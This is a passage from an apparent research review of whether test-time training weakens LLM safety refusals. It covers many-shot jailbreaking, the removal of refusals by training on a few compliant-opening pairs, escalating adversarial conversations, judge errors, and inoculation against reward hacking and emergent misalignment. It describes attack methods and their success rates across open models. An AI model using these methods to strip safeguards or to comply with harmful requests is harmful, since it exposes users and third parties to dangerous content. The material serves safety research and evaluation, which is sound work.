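Deeper safety training helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, which suggests that shallowness isn't the only cause. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. When they forced the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. The retrained model also stayed safer after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety training, although in several tests it produced harmful answers less often than the original model did after the same fine-tuning.

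Training on harmful data also affects more than the opening of a response. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of Course I Can!*, found that training Llama 3 8B on harmful data raised the rate of harmful content after a refusal opening from 3.67% to 78%, while two earlier methods that used harmless data left it at 3% to 5%. They trained on 5,000 examples, far more than any test-time update would use, so a few steps may still act mostly on the opening. But that explanation seems to fit harmless data better than harmful data such as a many-shot prompt.

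The depth of safety training also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the safety examples in training, which almost tripled how strongly models suppressed the text between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer. Results from Llama 2 may therefore not carry over to models trained with newer methods.

Researchers have also begun to look for shallowness inside the network. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples did not erase the internal signal for refusal, but the signal for compliance grew stronger and overtook it. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into the fine-tuned model at the start of the answer recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful text even deep into an answer. *Beyond Shallow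 Alignment* (2026) cites studies that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and most of its causal effect to about 5% of neurons.

If the model still recognises harm, refusals should be as easy to restore as they are to remove. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports full recovery from harmful fine-tuning with a single safety example. A refusal in the text that a system trains on might therefore undo much of an earlier update. Making the fine-tuned model start its response with a refusal was less reliable. Guo and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had given extra safety training. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. The second result is hard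 to explain if fine-tuning had changed only how the model starts its responses.

Guo and colleagues find the main change in the MLPs of the last layers. End-to-End Test-Time Training updates MLPs in that part of the network, so a safety-trained model of that design might be especially easy to damage, unless its second MLPs, which stay fixed, protect it.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several rival explanations for the loss of safety, including a tendency to revert towards behaviour from the original training and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety data. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. This seems about right, since there is much better evidence that a few steps can remove refusals than there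 is for any explanation of why.

### Updates that last for one answer

Fine-tuning normally changes a model permanently. Antonelli and colleagues tested whether refusals are as fragile when the weights change for only one answer. They used seven open chat models from the Llama 3, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 50 harmful requests, they updated the model for one, two, five or ten steps, sampled ten answers and reset the weights. The results below are best-of-ten rates for adapters unless stated otherwise. Updating all the weights, which they did only in the five smaller models, gave similar results.

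In the mildest test, the model trained on the plain harmful request, with no example of compliance. The average success rate rose from 4% to 17%, but the 17% uses the best step count for each model, which makes the effect look larger. With the same number of steps for every model, the average was 12.9% after one step, 9.7% after two, 7.4% after five and 5.7% after ten, when the effect had nearly disappeared. Most of the increase came from smaller models, especially Qwen2.5 7B, which went from 2% to 38% after one step. Llama 3 70B rose from 4% to at most 8%, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its starting rate of 2%, which is one request out of 50. Learning to predict a harmful request can evidently make a model more likely to comply than refuse, but the effect is modest and doesn't appear in every model.

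Training on five request-answer pairs had a far larger effect. The answers in these pairs were only the opening words of a compliant reply, with no harmful content beyond what the request itself contained. None of the pairs used the request under test, and the pairs were not in the prompt when the model answered. Antonelli and colleagues also ran a comparison in which a frozen model read the same five pairs as earlier turns of the conversation:

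| Model | Pairs read only | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34% | 82% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma 7B | 42% | 24% | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 8% | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 10% | 28% | 94% | 86% |
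| Average | 10.9% | 42.9% | 74.9% | 94.9% | 90.0% |

The average was 95% at each model's best step count. With a single answer instead of ten, the average was 72% after five steps, compared with 4% for reading. On a second set of 100 harmful requests, the best-of-ten average was 86%.

The two largest models resisted for longer, but Llama 3 70B still reached 94% and Qwen3 32B reached 78%. Antonelli and colleagues had tuned the step size for the smaller models and only adapted those settings for the two large ones, so better tuning might have removed some of the difference. They also tested GPT-OSS 120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, through a commercial fine-tuning service. Training on five pairs raised it to 86% after five steps and 100% after ten, while training on the plain request left it at 0%.

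How a model responds to reading the pairs gives almost no indication of how it will respond to training on them. Five models complied with no requests after reading the pairs, but after one training step their compliance rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Gemma 7B was the model most affected by reading, but it was among the models less affected by a single step. These results are fairly good evidence against forecasting the harm from training based on success rates in short prompts. They are weaker evidence against forecasts based on likelihoods, which can change while success rates are still zero. The differences after one step also partly reflect the step size chosen for each model.

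The number of pairs mattered less than the number of steps. Antonelli and colleagues trained three of the models on a single pair. After five steps, Llama 3 8B reached 98% and Qwen3 8B reached 100%, the same as with five pairs. Gemma 7B reached 48% with one pair and 94% with five, but updating all its weights raised the one-pair result to 96%. One step on five pairs left Llama 3 8B at 0%. The many-shot curve plots risk against the number of examples, which may be the wrong variable for a system that can take several steps on each one.

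Training also generalised across topics. Antonelli and colleagues trained all the weights of four of the smaller models for five steps on five pairs from a single category of harm, such as computer crime or harassment. The average success rate across the four models exceeded 85% for almost every combination of training and test category. The effect of reading examples in the prompt seems to depend more on topic, since examples of discrimination alone had failed to elicit deception from Claude 2.0.

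### Too many steps, and broken answers

More training did not always produce more harmful answers. Between five and ten steps, the success rate fell from 78% to 60% in Qwen3 32B and from 94% to 86% in Llama 3 70B. The ten-step runs used smaller steps, so they were not continuations of the five-step runs. The fine-tuning service gives a cleaner comparison because its settings stayed the same. There, the success rate in Qwen3 8B fell from 56% after five steps on the pairs to 2% after ten. The 2023 study by Qi and colleagues similarly found that extra passes over harmless data did not always make the model more harmful. They suggested that an overtrained model also becomes worse at writing harmful answers.

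Overtraining also makes harm harder to measure. A model overtrained on a few short texts may keep repeating the opening of a compliant answer or produce gibberish. Such an answer contains nothing harmful, but an automatic judge can misclassify it because it starts like a harmful one. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 broken outputs from their experiments, and their judge, Llama 3 70B, classified every one as unsafe.

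They say that this can inflate attack success by up to 13 percentage points. The number comes from adding the 50 broken outputs to a benchmark of 300 answers that people had already labelled. The judge was wrong on 27 of the original 300 (91% accuracy) and on all 50 of the added outputs, which made 77 mistakes out of 350 (78% accuracy). The 13-point drop therefore depends on how many broken outputs they added, and with 100 of the same kind it would have been about 23 points. In a real experiment, the inflation depends on how often the updated model breaks down.

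Their correction is sound, though. An answer counts as a success only if the judge rates it harmful and it passes a second automatic check, which tests only whether it is coherent and has some substance. A version of this check that allowed for answers cut off at a length limit caught all 50 broken outputs without rejecting any additional genuine answers. The reported rates already include the correction, so broken text is unlikely to explain a rise from 11% to 95%.

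Judge error could matter more for small effects. The corrected judge still labeled 21 safe answers in the benchmark as harmful. With best-of-ten scoring, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers at random would give about 10% of requests at least one false success. The low rates before training suggest that the judge rarely mislabels ordinary refusals, but it may mislabel an updated model's odd answers more often. The rise from 4% to 17% on plain requests is therefore less certain than the results with pairs.

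Refusals of harmless requests also rose and fell as training continued in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B. In Qwen3 8B, training an adapter on the five pairs raised these refusals from 13% to 61% after one step, then cut them to 3% after two and below 1% after five. In Llama 3 8B, they fell from 30% to 8% after two steps and rose to 58% after five. These figures, from Antonelli and colleagues, conflict with their report that such refusals fell consistently, which would mean the models had simply become more compliant. Some of the apparent refusals may be broken answers, because the test for refusals checks only whether the model declined to help.

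### Five trained pairs and 128 read examples

With 128 examples in its prompt, Claude 2.0 complied with 29% to 64% of harmful requests, depending on the category. Training on five pairs brought seven other models to 95% compliance. Because the results come from different models, dividing 128 by 5 is not enough to show that training on one example has the same effect as putting at least 25 in a prompt.

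The two results can't be compared as a ratio. They come from different models, requests and judges, and the 95% figure is based on ten tries per model. Five steps on five pairs also use each pair five times, for 25 passes in total, so "five examples" understates the training. The texts differ too, since each example in Claude 2.0's prompt contained a full harmful answer, and the longest prompts averaged about 340 tokens per example. All five training pairs together probably had fewer than 340 tokens.

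The comparison within Antonelli and colleagues' study avoids most of these problems because it uses the same models, requests and pairs for both methods. Training on the pairs did far more than putting them in the prompt. But the study tested prompts with only five examples, a number at which Claude 2.0 also complied with almost nothing. Finding how many examples in the prompt match one training example would mean adding more until the prompt had the same effect as training, and some of these models might never reach that point. Poisoning studies that vary the number of harmful examples can help show how the effect of training grows.

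This experiment also differs from a system that trains on its own context. Its models either read the pairs or trained on them, never both, so it doesn't show what training adds for a model that can still see the examples. Measuring that requires running the same conversation with and without updates. Antonelli and colleagues also reset the weights after each request, so their results can't show how long the harm would last in a system that kept its updates.

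Finally, the training text in these experiments was unusual because nearly all of it was either harmful requests or the first words of compliance. According to the shallow-refusal explanation, training on those first words should do the most damage. A long-context system would train on complete answers, in batches of about a thousand tokens. The 15-token openings of five examples would make up only 75 of those tokens, or about 7% of the batch. Their gradients would also be smaller if the model had already read earlier examples.

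## The view that training on the context adds little or weakens the effect

Training on a long many-shot prompt is probably much less efficient at removing refusals than training on a few compliant openings repeated over several steps. Antonelli and colleagues found only a weak effect from training on a plain harmful request, and Feng and colleagues found that updates brought no consistent increase for some streams of queries. Training on a many-shot prompt might therefore add little to the effect of reading it, and might weaken the effect when the weights replace examples the model could otherwise have read.

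Even then, the updates could do some harm. A system with a short attention window might comply less often than the many-shot curve predicts, since that curve is measured with full attention, but the updates could still make it comply more often than it would with the window alone.

### What compression loses

A full-attention model keeps a separate record of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text. End-to-End Test-Time Training has a fixed amount of storage for text outside the attention window. In the version with 760 million parameters, that storage is the 88 million weights that change during use.

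The passkey test by Tandon and colleagues shows what this loses. These are the success rates at each length:

| Length of text | Share inside the 8K window | Full attention | Window with updates | Window without updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 50% | 100% | 46% | 50% |
| 32K | 25% | 100% | 24% | 26% |
| 64K | 13% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128K | 6% | 99% | 6% | 7% |

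At every length, the model seems to have recalled no more with the updates than with the window alone. The same happened with harder targets. At 128K tokens, full attention retrieved a number 86% of the time and a long random identifier 64% of the time, while the model with updates retrieved them 5% and 3% of the time. Two designs that compress earlier text by means other than gradient steps, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, also did poorly. Each retrieved the passkey 7% of the time at that length.

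Attention can pick out the examples in a prompt that are most like the final request, so poor recall of individual examples could weaken many-shot jailbreaking. For most categories of harm, Claude 2.0 complied less when the prompt contained no examples on the topic of the request. A model that has merged 200 examples into one change to its weights can't look up the closest one, so it would probably lose whatever part of the effect depends on a close match.

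The best reply is that a repeated pattern survives compression much better than a passkey does. Suppose each batch of text moves the weights one unit towards complying and ten units in a random, unrelated direction. After 50 batches, the movement towards complying totals 50 units, while the random movements partly cancel and total about 71 (10 × √50). A detail that appears in only one batch contributes one unit, a fiftieth of what the pattern contributes, against the same random movement. Real gradients are less regular than this, and they shrink as the model learns the pattern, but the calculation shows how a system could forget every example and still learn to comply.

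The five-pair experiments support this reply because the trained models complied with new requests without the pairs in the prompt. However, these experiments are weaker evidence about a single pass over a long text.

### The same information in a prompt and in training data

Even if an update stores the examples well, the model may apply them too narrowly. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one condition, they put all or a large part of the training set in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the training set, generally for 200 to 1,000 steps, and asked the questions without the training set in the prompt. They scored multiple-choice questions by which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

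| Material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities | Name the person from a description, after seeing only the name first | Reading almost perfect, training almost always wrong |
| 100 comparisons between made-up things, each repeated ten times | Reverse the comparison | Reading better, by a smaller margin |
| 69 syllogisms with made-up words | Draw the conclusion | Reading much better, training above chance |
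| 2,200 short articles about 110 made-up categories | Reversals, deductions and facts about barely mentioned categories | Reading moderately better overall, with little advantage on the barely mentioned categories |

If training on a many-shot prompt generalises this narrowly, it might make the model more compliant with requests like the ones in the examples and leave its other refusals mostly intact. Having the model read the examples would then be more dangerous than training it on them.

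The effect may also be small because a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it already makes that sentence likely. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this explanation for a side experiment in which they split their documents into single sentences and trained on each separately. Splitting consistently helped when the documents stated the same fact in several ways. The same would apply to the later examples in a many-shot prompt. By contrast, in the puzzle experiments by Akyürek and colleagues, training worked better with the other examples in context. But their system also kept the examples in the prompt when it answered, so learning to use them was an advantage.

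Fine-tuning matched or beat reading in several cases. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out rephrasings and inferences from the training set, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded set often beat reading the original. In a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, even plain fine-tuning beat reading on some tests, including syllogisms. The model's size is relevant because most research on test-time training uses small models. Lampinen and colleagues also taught models an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Reading worked better with few examples, but its results stayed about the same as the number grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. On this task, the models did about as well on new combinations of rules as on combinations they had seen.

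Complying with requests is probably more like a procedure than a fact. A varied many-shot prompt also resembles the enlarged training sets because it shows the same behaviour in many wordings.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for fine-tuning. The study used artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow fixed grammar rules. It gave 18 open models the same strings either as prompt examples or as training data, then tested whether the models assigned a higher probability to a correct string than to one with a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all the models scored above 0.99 after training on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models. Fine-tuning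 was better in most models when the test used the same language, and its lead grew with more examples. The two methods did equally well on altered versions of the language, and both succeeded only on the version closest to the original.

However, Ghosh and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes and kept the best result, which typically came after 7 or 8 passes in Llama 2 models and 37 in Llama 3 models. They say some earlier studies that favoured prompts were unfair to fine-tuning because they used only one to five passes. But a long-context system normally makes one pass over its prompt, so those studies are closer to how such a system works. The models Ghosh and colleagues trained also had no instruction tuning, so their results can't show whether training weakens refusals.

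The best reply to the argument from generalisation comes from the celebrity test, where the fine-tuned model learned always to prefer the names it had seen as answers in training, whatever the question. This is a serious fault in a test of reasoning, but overusing a compliant opening in the same way may be enough for a jailbreak. Crude generalisation could therefore make an update worse at teaching facts but better at removing refusals.

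### Conduct to continue and evidence to consult

Liu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro responded differently to bad advice presented as an assistant's replies than to the same advice presented as excerpts to consult. The difference held when they repeated the comparison with ten separate sets of eight bad answers about finance and ten sets about extreme sports. They tested each set on 64 questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers.

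Presenting the text as an assistant's replies raised the share of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The increase ranged from 11 to 44 points across the sets. It remained when Liu and colleagues dropped all questions related to money, danger, medicine or breaking the law. On the other 35 questions, the share for finance was 28.6% with this presentation and 1.1% without it, and the shares for sports were 31.4% and 1.4%.

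Further tests separated the effect of the prompt's layout from the effect of a request to continue in the same manner. A question-and-answer layout had no effect when labels identified the answers as bad examples or as other people's cases. A log of assistant replies led to 3.9% misaligned answers on its own and 52.3% with the request. Adding the request to the excerpts raised the rate from zero to 68.0%. The request had no effect when the advice was sound, so the high rates required both bad advice and a request to continue it.

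The apparent source of the text mattered in one model. When asked to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the bad financial advice came from earlier assistant turns, and less than 2% of the time if it came from a software tool. Gemini gave misaligned answers with either source. A system message describing the text as untrusted evidence cut Gemini's rates from 40–56% to zero.

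This is a reason to expect updates to weaken the effect. A many-shot prompt presents harmful answers as behavior to continue, and a frozen model processes the answers together with that framing. Once the examples leave the attention window, the framing is no longer in the model's input. If the weights retain the answers' content but not how the prompt presented them, the answers' remaining influence could be closer to that of the excerpts.

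### Whether training preserves the framing

A plain next-token loss doesn't settle whether the framing survives. For a harmful sentence s inside a frame f, the loss is

−log P(s | f)

An update could reduce the loss on the training text equally by making s more likely only inside that frame or by making it more likely everywhere. If the change stays within the frame, the model will answer a request without the frame roughly as before, and the harm will be smaller than the many-shot curve implies. If the change spreads, training on a document may be unsafe even when it is safe for the model to read.

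There is some good evidence that what a model learns in training can stay tied to the prompt it was trained with. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that developers can limit unwanted side effects of fine-tuning by adding a single system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour to the training data, then removing the prompt after training. A second 2025 paper with the same main title reports that the technique could reduce flattery, toxic language and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour from the original model also tended to protect better. A plausible explanation is that such an instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training does less to make it more likely under other prompts.

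The early examples in a many-shot prompt may partly protect the model from the effects of training on the later ones. Like an inoculation prompt, they make compliance more likely in context, so training on the later examples may mostly teach the model to comply when its context contains many examples of compliance. This protection should be stronger when the in-context effect is stronger. It would not apply to the first few examples, because the system trains on them before the context has had much effect.

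Training on every token doesn't rule out this protection. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed accompanying bad traits more strongly when the loss covered the system prompt and user messages as well as the assistant's answers. Systems that train on their whole context also compute the loss on all of these parts, but the experiment made three passes over a fine-tuning set rather than training on a single prompt.

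Other experiments show that fine-tuning can change behaviour outside the setting of the training examples. The 2026 paper *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested the models in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. Fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, the rate rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Checking that each training text is harmless in its own setting is therefore not enough to rule out misalignment elsewhere.

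In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary work at Anthropic on documents that discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. Training a model on these documents could increase or decrease its reward hacking. Training on some text may therefore change a model's behavior even though the text contains no behavior to copy.

The strongest reply to the framing argument is that behaviour confined to one frame can still return under a new prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which inoculation had suppressed bad behaviour. The behaviour was more likely to reappear when a new prompt produced internal activity similar to the training prompt's. Similarity in wording only partly predicted which prompts would do this. If the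 same holds for updates on a many-shot prompt, a tester who tried only bare requests might find little wrong, while a few new examples of compliance could bring the behaviour back. A system that keeps its updates for a whole session would be more exposed than one that resets after each answer, because later turns often resemble earlier ones.

### Limits on how far the weights can move

Developers can also limit the effect by updating only a few layers and taking small or infrequent steps. These limits make the model measurably less useful, because they restrict what the weights can learn from useful prompts as well as harmful ones. When Tandon and colleagues updated too few blocks, their model performed worse on long texts than one with full attention. Its predictions also became significantly worse when they increased the batch size beyond 1K tokens, which meant fewer updates.

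The fixed second MLP is expected to improve safety, but this has not been shown. With updates switched off, the modified 760-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.825, almost the same as the 2.827 of an ordinary Transformer. The extra layers alone therefore barely affect the loss, but this comparison doesn't test whether they protect anything once updates begin.

Adapters apply the same protection even more strictly, since all of the original weights stay fixed. Yet Antonelli and colleagues removed most refusals using adapters, and Feng and colleagues raised attack success by updating only a small adapter, so keeping the safety-trained weights does not ensure that the model keeps behaving as it did.

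Small learning rates should limit the damage from each step, but they may offer no better trade-off between learning and safety. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad answers and measured how far the bad behaviour spread to unrelated questions. In most cases, it spread further as the training loss fell. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate during training. No schedule made the model meaningfully safer without also making it learn the training data less well. This test covered only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that a smaller learning rate helps mainly because the model learns less.

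A long prompt can also cancel the benefit of small steps. Suppose each step on compliant text raises the log-odds of complying by just 0.05. Starting from −3, one step moves the compliance rate from 4.7% to 5.0%, which an ordinary test would miss. A 256-shot prompt produces about 50 steps in End-to-End Test-Time Training. If they all had the same effect on the log-odds, the rate would reach 38%. The steps would probably shrink as the examples became less surprising, but a safe step size would still depend on how many steps a user can cause. Capping the total change would address this more directly, but the system would then retain less of a long, harmless document.

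## The same conversation with and without updates

A direct test of these views needs two copies of a model in the same conversation, one that trains on the text and one that doesn't. Feng and colleagues ran this comparison on four open chat models: Qwen3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B (in the 4-billion-parameter class). For each of 100 harmful requests, they prepared twelve user messages on one topic, escalating to the harmful request itself. They fixed the messages in advance, so both copies received the same ones.

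The updating copy answered each of the first eleven messages and then took a training step on that message, using the method of Hu and colleagues. It answered the twelfth message, the test request, with the adapter trained on the first eleven, and never trained on the twelfth. The frozen copy answered all twelve with its original weights.

The two conversations still diverged because each copy's own replies stayed in its context. The comparison therefore measures the full effect of switching updates on, including any change in the earlier replies.

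### How much the updates added

| Model | Single answer, frozen | Single answer, updating | Average of ten samples, frozen | Average of ten samples, updating | Best of ten, frozen | Best of ten, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 72% | 51% | 69% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 63% | 48% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 14% | 28% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 14% | 22% | 19% | 43% |
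| Average | 34% | 47% | 32% | 45% | 44% | 66% |

Updates raised the success rate by an average of 13 percentage points for single answers and 22 for best of ten. With 100 requests per model, chance can move a rate by about five points. The 10-point gain on Gemma would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but all four models moved in the same direction on every measure.

The gains look more alike in log-odds. Averaged over ten samples, updates raised the log-odds of complying by 0.55 to 0.83 in every model, although the frozen models' compliance rates ranged from 14% to 51%. Spread evenly over eleven updates, that is 0.05 to 0.08 per update.

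The best-of-ten rate rose more than the others because the updates made the models comply with requests they had previously refused every time. In 1,000 samples, frozen Llama 3.1 8B gave 143 harmful answers, all to 20 of the 100 requests, and it complied with those 20 about 72% of the time. With updates, it gave 276 harmful answers to 51 requests and complied with those about 54% of the time. Gemma shows the same pattern. A tester who took one answer per request would miss many of the newly vulnerable requests. The ten samples all continued one conversation, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the whole conversation were run again.

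The grading model matched human labels on 96% of 200 answers, and all eight errors were harmless answers it labeled harmful. The rates are therefore probably a little too high for both copies. These errors could produce a false difference between the copies only if updates led to more borderline answers, and they are unlikely to explain a doubling.

The conversation itself raised compliance far more than the updates did. When Feng and colleagues sent Qwen3 8B the final requests with no conversation before them, it complied with 1%, against 59% at the end of the frozen conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) similarly reports that, without any updates, the rate of safe answers in simulated conversations with a persistent hostile user fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh. So the updates added to an attack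 that already worked fairly well on two of the four models.

### The updated model's own replies

For Qwen3 8B, Feng and colleagues also separated the two routes by which an update can affect the final answer, the weights and the transcript. They took the transcript from either session, or no transcript at all, and combined it with either the original or the adapted weights. Each cell gives the single-answer rate and then the best-of-ten rate:

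| Transcript in the context | Original weights | Adapted weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the frozen session | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the updating session | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

Changing only the weights, with the frozen session's transcript in the context, raised the single-answer rate by 7 points and the best-of-ten rate by 4. Changing only the transcript raised them by 1 and 13 points, and changing both raised them by the full 14 and 18. Most of the best-of-ten gain therefore appeared in a model with its original safety-trained weights when its context contained the updating copy's replies.

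This matters for any plan to contain the harm by resetting the adapter, because a reset restores the weights but leaves the earlier replies in the conversation, and the original model continues from them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* gives some independent reason to think that accumulated replies matter. In the later turns of its conversations, the simulated user's messages became safer but the assistant's answers did not recover, so the latest message alone can't explain the assistant's behaviour.

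The crossed runs used a stricter rule than the main experiment for choosing which messages to train on, skipping those the model already predicts well. It skipped at most 2% of messages, and success rates changed by no more than 4 points on any model. The stricter rule also scales down every training loss by the same factor, but the optimiser largely cancels a constant factor because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. The similar success rates therefore don't show that the size of the updates hardly matters, and how the harm grows with larger steps is still unknown.

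### What remains without the conversation

The bottom row of the table is the most direct evidence so far on whether the effect outlasts the prompt. If the model only reads the examples, their effect disappears with the prompt because the weights don't change. After the weights were updated, some of the effect remained even with no conversation in the context. The model with adapted weights complied with 8% of the final requests on a single try and 35% in the best of ten, compared with 1% and 5% for the original model.

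Most of the harm still depended on the conversation. Removing the conversation cut the adapted model's single-answer rate from 73% to 8%. A provider who tested the adapted model once on each request, without the conversation, would find a modest problem and miss the much higher rate in context.

The remaining effect was also narrow. Feng and colleagues tried the adapters on the final requests of the other 99 conversations, and the single-answer rate was 2.1%, against 1% for the original weights. If they tried every adapter on every other request, the 2.1% comes from about 9,900 answers, so the difference is probably real, though very small. The effect of the five-example training by Antonelli and colleagues spread to nearly all categories of harm. The training text probably explains the contrast, since the Antonelli examples included the opening words of compliant replies, which can begin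 an answer to almost any request. An adapter trained only on one user's requests learns mostly what requests on that topic look like.

The 2.1% rate for other requests covers single answers only. On each adapter's own request, the best-of-ten rate was more than four times the single-answer rate, so ten tries on other requests might have shown more spread than the single answers did.

The experiment also tested persistence only in a limited sense. The researchers tested the adapter immediately after its eleventh update, and the system discarded it when the session ended. They did not test whether further training on ordinary messages would remove the effect, or carry an adapter into a second session. The experiment shows that the effect can remain after the text that caused it is removed, but it is unknown how long the effect would last in a system that kept its updates for days.

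### Which text the system trains on

Perhaps any eleven updates would have loosened the refusals a little, whatever the text. To check, Feng and colleagues kept the original conversation in the context and trained the adapter on something else. These are averages over the four models:

| Text used for the updates | Single answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 34.3% | 43.8% |
| The conversation's own messages | 47.3% | 66.0% |
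| Harmless messages on the same topic | 33.8% | 43.5% |
| Harmful messages from a conversation on another topic | 34.5% | 48.3% |
| Harmless instructions on unrelated topics | 31.8% | 43.5% |

According to the paper, replacing the text removes most of the gain. On average, replacing it with harmless text removed all of the gain. Only text that was both harmful and on the topic of the final request had a large effect.

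Results for individual models were less consistent. Training on harmless messages about the same topic raised Llama 3.1 8B's best-of-ten rate from 20% to 30%. Training on unrelated instructions raised Gemma's from 19% to 28% and lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 69% to 58%. Some of this is noise, and some may be the mild damage to refusals that ordinary fine-tuning data is known to cause. The averages still count against the idea that a few small training steps on arbitrary text weaken refusals by themselves.

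Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other kinds of adversarial conversation, in which the messages before the last contained no openly harmful request. With one kind, updates changed the single-answer rate by −2, +3, −12 and −10 points on the four models, and the best-of-ten rate by 0, +4, +1 and −16, so updating made the attack less effective on some models. With the other kind, no rate on any model moved by more than 2.5 points.

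Both kinds had only five turns, so the adapter received four updates instead of eleven, which may be part of the reason. The messages in the kind that produced losses also repeated one harmless instruction. The models' average loss on each message fell from 3.1–3.9 nats per token at the second update to 1.5–2.0 at the fourth, a sign that the adapter was learning that instruction. A many-shot prompt repeats its format in the same way, so some of its training signal would go into learning the format rather than compliance.

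The order of the messages mattered too. Shuffling the first eleven messages cut the average best-of-ten rate from 44% to 27% in the frozen models and from 66% to 46% in the updating ones, so the gain from updates fell only from 22 points to 19. Reversing the messages cut the gain to 9 points. On single answers the gain fell by a larger share, from 13 points to 9 with shuffled messages and 3 with reversed ones. Gradual escalation seems to contribute a great deal to the effect of reading the conversation, and somewhat less to the effect of training on it.

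In another variant, the user sent the final request at every turn. Updates changed the best-of-ten rate by at most 2 points on three models but raised it from 4% to 26% on Llama 3.1 8B. Antonelli and colleagues found a similarly small and uneven effect from training on a plain harmful request.

### Why training on requests could change the answer

To explain why training on the user's words changes the answers, Feng and colleagues extend the approximation by Hu and colleagues from one update to a series. For any answer y to the final request, with the conversation held fixed,

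log P_adapted(y) − log P_original(y) ≈ Σ ⟨Δφ_t, ∇log P_original(y)⟩, summing over the eleven updates

Δφ_t is the change that update t made to the adapter. Each update contributes one inner product, so many small updates in the same direction can add up to a larger change in the answer's log-probability.

Hu and colleagues found that the product is nearly always positive for a question and its own answer. In an escalating conversation, the later messages are close to the final request, so an update on one of them should also make answers to that request more likely. Updates on unrelated or harmless text should have little effect. The replacement results fit these predictions well.

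As with a single update, though, the sum has to be larger for compliant answers than for refusals, and similarity between the messages and the request doesn't guarantee that. The success rates are offered as evidence for the argument, but measuring the inner products separately for compliant answers and refusals would test it much more directly.

Training on the repeated request did almost nothing on three models, even though no text is closer to the final request. One plausible explanation is that the message is no longer surprising after a few steps, so its gradients shrink. Another is that a model that refuses at the first turn then has a conversation full of its own refusals in its context, which could outweigh the small effect of the weight updates. The approximation leaves out the effect of these refusals because it holds the conversation fixed. For the same reason, it can explain only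 part of the result on Qwen3 8B, where much of the best-of-ten gain came through changes in the transcript.

### The four views after this experiment

The updates added 13 points even though the models could attend to the entire conversation. They would have added nothing if they only stored what the context already provides, so pure substitution fails in this setting, at least for some text. An update could still act like a second reading, but that remains possible mostly because nobody tested it against a frozen copy that reads each message twice. The adapter was also a poor replacement for the conversation. Compliance was 8% with the adapted weights alone, compared with 59% with the original weights and the frozen transcript. Some of that shortfall is unsurprising, since the adapter never trained on the assistant's replies.

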